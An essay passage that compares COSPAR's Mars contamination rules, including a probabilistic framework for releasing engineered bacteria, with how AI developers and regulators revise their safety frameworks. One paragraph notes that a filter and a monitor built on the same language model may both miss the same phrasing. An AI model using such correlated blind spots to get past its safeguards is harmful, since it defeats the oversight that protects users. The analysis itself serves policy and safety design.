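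The dark streaks that complicated Curiosity's route looked like seeping brine, another possible source of water, but in 2017 Colin Dundas and colleagues found that they end on slopes where dry sand would stop flowing, which makes brine less likely. Studies of how microbes spread are also reassuring. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) found that spores dispersing from a lander are unlikely to contaminate samples that later missions test for life.

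Other evidence suggests that life is hardier than the limits imply. In a 2026 experiment with simulated Martian soil, DNA accumulated at a water activity of 0.34, which could mean that microbes were reproducing well below COSPAR's limit of 0.5. The researchers added that Mars today never has enough warmth and enough available water in the same place at the same time. If other laboratories confirm the result, COSPAR may have to lower the limit, but a lower limit alone would not mean that the cold, dry surface is habitable.

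The evidence therefore supports a low probability of growth on most of the surface, but it can't rule out growth in unusual places underground or in caves. In June 2026 the National Academies were still gathering experts to identify what research a risk model would need, as announced in Astrobiology's *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP) (Virtual Meeting June 1-2, 2026)* (2026). Modellers can now replace some of the guesses of 1978 with measured temperatures and humidity, but they have no measurements from places that no spacecraft has visited.

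### A very large number of bacteria

A recent proposal shows how much a probability limit could allow. Pioneer Labs, a Californian research organisation, is engineering bacteria that could help settlers make materials on Mars. Pedersen, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms*, describe how to estimate a strain's probability of growth:

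1. Researchers put a very large number of cells in comfortable conditions, except for one Martian hardship such as a lack of food.
2. They wait about two months and check for growth.
3. If nothing grows among N cells, they take 3/N as an upper limit on each cell's chance of growing, with 95 per cent confidence.
4. They repeat the test with a different hardship and multiply the two limits.

For one strain, the limits were 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ without food and 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ in very dry conditions. Multiplying them gives 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴, so a mission could release up to 5.6 × 10¹⁹ cells and keep the calculated probability of contamination at or below 1 in 10,000. That is about 560 cubic metres of dense culture, or nearly 200 trillion times the number of spores that COSPAR allows on an ordinary lander's surfaces.

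The laboratory work is useful because it replaces expert opinion with a measurement on a known organism. However, the multiplication is valid only if every released cell faces both hardships and the hardships act independently. A leaking tank would spill food along with the bacteria, so the cells might not starve, at least until the liquid froze. Pedersen and colleagues also do not consider that Martian soil may hold extremely thin films of nearly pure water. More than half of this strain's cells survived 69 days without food, so some might last until conditions improved.

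A deeper problem with multiplying the chances for single cells is that those chances all depend on where the leak goes. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a place with both food and water, and at least some of the bacteria would grow there, the probability of contamination is about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the limit, however many cells fail to grow in a dry flask.

AI developers make the same mistake if they multiply the failure rates of two safeguards without checking whether they fail together. If a filter and a monitor each miss one harmful request in 1,000, the pair might miss only one in a million. But if both rely on the same language model, a phrasing that fools one will often fool the other, and the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

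Una Nattermann, a co-founder of Pioneer Labs and one of the framework's two lead scientists, is a member of M-FORCE. Her organisation would benefit from a rule that accepts its method, although seven other outside members can disagree with her. NASA could keep her relevant expertise and reduce the conflict of interest by having other members judge that method and by publishing all members' interests with the final report.

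### The argument about "overprotection"

Astrobiologists had been arguing about these rules for more than a decade before 2026. *The Overprotection of Mars* (2013), by Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, argued that if Earth microbes can live on Mars, meteorites and earlier spacecraft have probably taken them there already, and if they can't, cleaning spacecraft to keep them out is unnecessary.

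The dilemma leaves out places where Earth microbes could live but haven't arrived. It also doesn't account for differences among Earth life. Microbes that arrived on a meteorite millions of years ago would have evolved separately ever since, and biologists would want to study them without confusing them with bacteria from a spacecraft clean room.

In *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* (2017), Fairén and three colleagues argued that contamination is inevitable once astronauts arrive, so robots should explore special regions first, even if agencies must relax the cleaning requirements to make this affordable. They thought scientists could recognise contaminants by comparing their genetic sequences with those of known Earth organisms.

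Rummel and Conley replied in *Four Fallacies and an Oversight* (2017). They disputed the cost of cleaning and argued that Fairén and colleagues had not shown that sending dirty robots now was better than risking contamination by people later. They considered genetic comparison especially risky in a place a spacecraft had already contaminated. They also argued that Fairén and colleagues had overlooked the risk that microbes might spoil the water and other resources future settlers would need.

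Rummel and Conley have the better argument about genetics. Comparing sequences works best if Martian life is very different from Earth's. But the two may be closely related if meteorites once carried life between the planets, as Fairén himself has argued. Biologists also haven't sequenced most of Earth's microbes, so an unfamiliar sequence would not prove that an organism was Martian.

The argument about time is stronger now that NASA is rewriting its rules with crews in mind. An international group of agencies is studying which Mars science should be done before people arrive, and it briefed COSPAR's Panel in January (IMEWG's *Mars Science Scope Prior to the Arrival of Humans (MSSPAH)* (2026)). Yet NASA's changes do little to help the missions Fairén wants. The directive keeps the existing requirements for missions looking for life, and M-FORCE isn't reviewing the rules for special regions.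 Large landers with other purposes could get easier rules first and contaminate Mars before the life-detection missions arrive.

### Who can change an AI rule

AI companies need far fewer people to agree before they can revise their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and two new versions by September 2025. Anthropic issued four versions between October 2024 and February 2026. Its 2024 version required its board to approve changes after consulting an independent trust that helps choose the board. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to its framework. None of the three companies needed permission from an outside body.

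Two of these revisions moved in opposite directions on the same risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, saying it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. In September Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Both companies had access to much the same published research, so the research can't fully explain both decisions. A shared panel would at least have had to discuss the difference.

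Competition has influenced some changes. OpenAI's April revision allows it to adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to hold back models on its own. It could cite its increasingly inconclusive tests, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also told Time that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. By contrast, COSPAR relaxed its lunar rules on the ground that most landers posed little danger to the scientific evidence on the Moon. Uncertainty about a model's abilities supports more caution, so only the competitive reason can justify a weaker promise.

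The timing of a revision can also raise doubts. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its level 3 security had to protect models from. Eight days later it released its first model under that level. The narrower scope may have been more realistic, but a company that revises a requirement just before having to meet it will find it hard to prove that the deadline did not influence the change.

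In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission enforces the AI Act but can't rewrite it alone. When it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, the European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to agree. The Commission pointed to late technical standards and presented the proposal as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive. Neither reason is evidence that hiring software or medical devices had become less dangerous. The proposal left the duties for the most capable general-purpose models in place.

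### The speed of revision

COSPAR is often slow, but its final approval usually takes only a few weeks:

| Revision | Panel's decision | Bureau's approval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 18 May 2021 | 3 June 2021 | 16 days |
| Restructured policy | 1 March 2024 | 20 March 2024 | 19 days |
| Icy worlds | 6 October 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 32 days |
| Mars, probabilistic route | 29 September 2026 | none listed by 2 November 2026 | at least 34 days |

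Most of the delay comes earlier, while scientists publish research and the Panel looks for agreement. The Panel began restructuring the policy in 2023 and finished within about a year, according to COSPAR, partly because it postponed the icy-worlds rules. Those took until late 2025. The Mars rules took even longer, if measured from the National Academies' 2006 advice to stop relying on spore counts.

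That pace suits Mars, which will be much the same in ten years, but it would be too slow for AI. Two models beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test the first time the institute used it. AI companies can already revise their rules quickly enough, but they don't routinely persuade outsiders before a change takes effect, as COSPAR does.

COSPAR also publishes a complete, dated version of each policy and explains the main changes. It exempts some projects from new rules, including, in the 2026 version, missions already in flight or at an advanced stage of development. For later crewed missions, COSPAR requires scientific review, justification and consensus before anyone relaxes the guidelines.

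Some AI laws already require part of this. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a material change to its framework, and the reason for it, within 30 days. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code must send its updated framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. In both cases the change can take effect before anyone outside the company has examined it.

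AI would need a different exemption for work already under way. Redesigning a half-built spacecraft is expensive, but a developer can add a safeguard to a model on its own servers within days. A stricter rule could therefore apply to existing models after a short grace period. A looser rule should apply only to models whose testing begins after the change, so that a company can't relax a threshold because its newest model is about to cross it.

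An AI standard could also use different procedures for tightening and loosening its thresholds. A small technical committee could tighten a threshold within days of a dangerous test result, but the stricter version would lapse after six months unless a full panel confirmed it. Only the full panel could loosen a threshold, and it would need published evidence and time for outsiders to respond. Developers would have a reason to produce that evidence, since the stricter threshold would stay in force while the panel considered the change.
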